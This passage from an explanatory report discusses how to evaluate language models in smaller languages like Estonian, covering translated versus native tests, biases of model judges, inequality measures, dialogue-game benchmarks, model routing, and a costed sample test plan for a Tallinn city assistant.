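The translated test worked well for choosing among very different models, even when the native test was an Estonian exam. But these models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, and almost any test will rank a very large model above a tiny one. A team that wants to know whether training improved one model needs a test that can detect smaller differences. The weak agreement on facts about Sweden may be partly due to the format, since that was the only test without answer options.

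Translation mistakes can make questions harder. In an Estonian example from Kuulmets, the pin in "I pricked myself with the pin" became a pencil case. Translated tests may also be too easy. Kuulmets suggests that models learn patterns from English training data that survive translation, which is plausible but needs better evidence. When Kuulmets tested an older model on questions about short Estonian passages, the model found the exact answer to 58.7% of machine-translated questions and 57.0% of native ones. That difference is too small to rely on, because the score on the 1,190 translated questions alone is uncertain by about 3 points either way. The two tests also used different passages.

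*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning on Greek. On 250 mathematics problems that people had translated into Greek, the original model scored 95.6% and one of the fine-tuned versions 93.6%. On machine-translated problems, the original scored 90.7% and the same fine-tuned version 95.3%. The same family of commercial models had translated the test and produced the training data, so the fine-tuned version had probably adapted to that family's style of Greek. Harder problems can't explain the original model's drop, because all three fine-tuned versions did slightly better on the machine translations. A team that used only the machine translations would have recorded a 4.6-point gain that probably did not exist.

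Errors in tests are another reason to involve people. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) analysed errors in Icelandic tests and found clear differences between the tests that people had written or translated and the rest.

Native questions can be inexpensive to produce. Lillepalu and Alumäe took 1,614 questions from Estonian exam papers published between 2003 and 2024, and scanned 400 cards from a board game to get 800 trivia questions. For declension, they paired each of 200 phrases with seven case forms and used a program to generate the correct answers. A model may have seen the answers to published questions in training, so a team also needs some new ones.

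### Who grades the answers

Unlike an exam, a letter or a conversation has no answer key, so it needs a judge. Many developers use a language model as the judge, which is cheap and fast but may work less well in some languages.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven model judges a right and a wrong answer to the same exam question and asked which was better. They used 11,478 questions in each of 15 languages, all professional translations of the same English originals. They swapped the order of the answers, because judges can favour an answer because of its position.

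The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two judges did little better than guessing. Accuracy differed more between languages in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. When the question and only one of the two answers were in English, most judges favoured the English answer, although they had been instructed to ignore language. When the question was in the other answer's language, the preference varied by judge.

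This may be because judges prefer text they find predictable. Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation between preference and perplexity, of about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity could therefore account for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences (the square of the correlation).

The judges had no answer key, so they were in effect answering two-option questions themselves. Some of the difference between languages is therefore the usual gap in answering questions across languages, and does not show how well a judge would apply an expert's key. For this reason, TaarofBench gave its judge a note on the expected behaviour.

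Even so, a judge that makes more mistakes in one language can distort a comparison. Suppose it accepts a share s of the good answers and mistakenly accepts a share f of the bad ones. If a share p of a model's answers are good, then

measured score = s · p + f · (1 − p)

In an invented example, a model answers well 80% of the time in both English and Yoruba. If the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones in English, the English score is 74%. If it accepts 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones in Yoruba, the Yoruba score is 64%. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the judge. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by s − f, the judge's acceptance rate for good answers minus its rate for bad ones. A real improvement of 10 points in Yoruba would be measured as 3 points.

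Model judges are more reliable in some languages than in others. Lillepalu and Alumäe found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with Estonian raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but model judges were unreliable in Bashkir. A team can check a judge by comparing its grades with people's grades on the same few hundred answers. Native speakers should grade anything that depends on whether a reply sounds natural or rude, because an answer key can't list every way of being rude.

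### Averages and the worst-served group

Suppose a company updates a model for one country and tests it on equal numbers of requests from four regions, with these invented results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 80 | 78 |
| North | 70 | 76 |
| West | 60 | 76 |
| South | 50 | 46 |
| Mean | 65 | 69 |
| Gini coefficient (lower is more equal) | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 58.8 | 63.0 |
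| Worst-served region | 50 | 46 |

The mean rises by 4 points while the South, already worst served, loses 4. The Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between two randomly chosen scores divided by twice the mean, also improves, because the West's large gain brings it closer to the top and this outweighs the South's loss. A common measure that combines quality and equality, the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, improves as well, so the South's loss is visible only in the separate scores.

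In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay and colleagues show how the Gini coefficient can mislead. On knowledge tests, the Indian model Sarvam-30B and Aya Expanse had almost the same coefficient, 0.110 and 0.112, but their average scores were 35% and 56%. Even for the model with the lowest coefficient, the gap between its best and worst languages was about a third of its average score.

The worst-served group's score tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If five groups would all score 60% on a very long test, but each is tested on only 100 questions, the lowest score will average about 54%. A team should therefore follow the same group before and after training, instead of comparing whichever group came last each time.

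No single measure of inequality explains where the differences come from. To find out, Uppadhyay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores of seven open models on 15 tests. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + test + language + model + interactions + noise

An interaction is a departure from what the separate effects predict, such as when a model does unusually well on one test. The table shows how the variation divides after accounting for features such as a language's script and family.

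| Source of variation | Knowledge tests | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| The model on a particular test | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| The model in a particular language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| The test in a particular language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Everything else, including noise | 9.2% | 27.3% |

A model that was good on one knowledge test was usually good on the others. But on reasoning tests, a model could be strong in mathematics and weak in common sense, so an average for "reasoning in Estonian" would depend heavily on which tests the team chose.

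Language features such as script, family and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variation between languages on knowledge tests and 92% on reasoning tests. A team could use these features to estimate how well a model will do in a language before testing it. But individual models still scored about 5 points higher or lower in particular languages for reasons the features didn't capture. Apertus gained only 4.4 points from its Estonian training, so such estimates are too rough to replace a test.

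### Conversations instead of single questions

Most multilingual tests consist of separate questions, often multiple-choice. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) instead had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain other words, and a copy of the same model guesses it. In another, two copies negotiate how to divide some items.

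A program checks whether the players follow the rules and reach the goal. The final score is the share of games completed multiplied by the average quality of play in those games. A model that completes 80% of its games with an average quality of 75 gets 60.

| Model | English | Estonian | Irish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
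| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 40.5 | 62.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 31.5 | 19.3 | 45.1 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 21.4 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 17.0 |

Multiple-choice tests can hide a model's trouble with tasks that take several turns, which these games expose. An earlier Apertus base model averaged 63.6% on the Estonian project's tests, where a model that can barely hold a conversation still gets points for choosing an option. In the games, a model that breaks the rules gets almost nothing. The two scales are not comparable, and Apertus 1.5 also did badly in English, so Estonian isn't its main problem.

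Across all the models in the games, the typical language other than English cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower.

The scores are weaker evidence of how well a model knows each language. Both commercial models did worse in Spanish than in Estonian, though they are unlikely to know Estonian better. Some of the Spanish games were probably harder or contained faults. Models translated and checked the game instructions, and native speakers reviewed them in only six languages, which did not include Spanish or Estonian. Each model also played only once in each language, and there were no human scores for comparison.

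Playing with a copy of itself may also inflate a model's score, because the copy could correctly interpret a clue that would puzzle an Estonian. None of the games tests manners. A test of customs such as taarof should also use conversations, with a person in the other role at least part of the time.

### Testing the product that people use

A company can save money by having a small model answer first and sending a question to a larger one only when the small model seems unsure. Speakers of some languages might then get the better model less often. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested whether this happens with three families of open models, on reading, knowledge and topic classification in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu.

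They measured the small model's confidence as the difference in probability between its two most likely answers. In one version, they pooled the questions in all four languages and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the large model. In the other, they sent half the questions in each language. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model family and test.

| Language | Sent to the large model when pooled | Accuracy when pooled | Accuracy with equal shares | Effect of pooling |
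|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% | −1.35 points |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% | +0.56 |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% | +0.26 |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% | +0.36 |

On average, English speakers lost the most from pooling, presumably because the small models were more confident in English. But English had the smallest share of questions sent to the large model in only five of the nine combinations. Bangla had the smallest share in three and Urdu in one. In the most unequal case, the shares for two languages differed by 30 percentage points.

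Hossen and colleagues present equal shares as a cheap way to remove this disparity. Equal shares give every language the same access to the large model, but they don't make the results equal. They mostly helped English, which already had the highest accuracy. The score of the worst-served language fell in five of the nine combinations and rose in one.

Whether a company routes questions at all may matter more to users than how it divides them. On the reading test, the large Qwen model scored 74.5% when it answered every question, while the pooled system scored 66.3%. The small models' confidence was also almost useless for deciding which knowledge questions to send on. On the fifth of these questions where they were most confident, they got 63% to 86% wrong.

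These models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, and commercial systems may route requests differently. But the results are a good reason to test the app the public will use, with the same settings, and to retest it when the provider changes something.

### A test plan for Estonian

Suppose the city of Tallinn has an assistant that answers residents' questions, and the city wants to know whether further training in Estonian would improve it. The city could build a test with three parts. The quantities, times and results in this plan are invented.

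| Part | Items | Source | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 400 | Residents' real questions, with personal details removed | Model judge with a key written by city staff; people check a sample |
| Scenes where a norm applies | 200 | Residents write them from experience | Three native speakers |
| Scenes where it does not apply | 200 | The same scenes with one detail changed | Three native speakers |

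For example, a user might ask the assistant to write to an official they have never met, which in Estonian would normally call for *teie*, the formal "you". In the matching scene, the user asks it to write to an old friend, and *teie* would sound cold. A model that always used *teie* would pass only the first scene. To test local facts, the team could add questions from a native exam collection such as INCLUDE-2.0.

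The test also needs a human baseline. Forty residents who did not help write the scenes could each reply to ten of them, and the graders would mark the replies without knowing which came from people. If residents often fail a scene, the expected behaviour is probably wrong or too strict. Their score is also a more sensible target for models than 100%.

| Invented results | Before | After | Residents |
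|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 66% | 72% | – |
| Norm applies | 45% | 70% | 84% |
| Norm does not apply | 85% | 68% | 92% |

The model has learned the norm but now applies it where it shouldn't. Averaging the two kinds of scene hides this problem, because the average rises from 65% before training to 69% after. The city would want to correct the problem before replacing the assistant.

The number of items determines how precise the scores are. For n independent items and a score p, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

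p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model scores 70%, the 95% margin of error is 9 points either way with 100 items, 6.4 with 200 and 4.5 with 400, so halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Giving both versions the same items makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on the 400 ordinary requests the new version corrects 60 of the old version's mistakes and makes 36 new ones. If b is the number corrected and c the number of new mistakes, the change and its interval are

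(b − c) / n ± 1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

The score rose by 6 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 10.8. If the team treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would widen to about −0.4 to 12.4, and the team could not rule out that nothing had changed.

Related items contain less information than independent ones. If the team wrote three variations of each scene and a model always passed or failed all three, 400 items would give only as much information as about 133 independent ones. Hossen and colleagues handled a similar problem by drawing questions at random 5,000 times, keeping all the language versions of a question together, and recalculating the result each time. They used the middle 95% of those results as the interval. Tallinn could resample its scenes the same way, keeping matching ones together.

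Several checks belong in any comparison before and after training:

- Decide the minimum acceptable score for each part before seeing any results.
- Keep the test out of the training data, and don't let the model that wrote the training examples write or translate the test.
- Look at each score separately, and don't use perplexity as a substitute for these tests.
- Repeat a smaller version in English and in Russian, which many Tallinn residents speak.
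- Test in each language whether the assistant still refuses dangerous requests.
- Record the cost of each answer as well as its quality.

### What it costs and whom the graders represent

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing 400 answer keys, 15 minutes each | 100 |
| Writing 200 pairs of scenes, 30 minutes each | 100 |
| Two people reviewing each of 400 scenes, 3 minutes each | 40 |
| Residents writing 400 replies, 3 minutes each | 20 |
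| Three people grading 1,200 replies to scenes, 2 minutes each | 120 |
| Two people checking 200 of the judge's decisions, 3 minutes each | 20 |
| Total | 400 |

At €25 an hour, the 400 hours of work cost €10,000, far less than the roughly $250,000 that Votee spent on training its Cantonese model. The scenes account for 70% of the hours. Testing another version later would take about 60 hours, because the keys, scenes and residents' replies already exist. A team with less money could use half as many scenes and accept wider intervals. Replacing the native graders with an unchecked model judge would be a worse way to save money, because the graders are there to notice what a model may miss.

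A more serious objection is that no panel represents a whole culture, because native speakers often disagree with each other. Thellmann and colleagues asked three language professionals in each of five countries whether exam and quiz questions required cultural or regional knowledge. All three agreed on 91% of the questions in Estonian but only 65% in Norwegian. People probably disagree more about whether a reply is rude, which is harder to judge.

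A small panel can also turn a minority view into the official answer by chance. If 30% of speakers hold a view, at least two of three randomly chosen graders will share it about 22% of the time. With nine graders, a majority will share it about 10% of the time. However, a larger panel does not correct for biased recruitment. For example, nine students from one university may share views that few other speakers hold.

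The team can recruit graders of different ages, regions and first languages, keep each grader's vote, and accept more than one reply where residents are divided. The results can show that most of a known group found a particular reply rude, but they can't prove that the assistant suits Estonians in general. If older and younger graders disagree about *teie*, the team should publish both scores and let the city decide which custom to follow in its letters.
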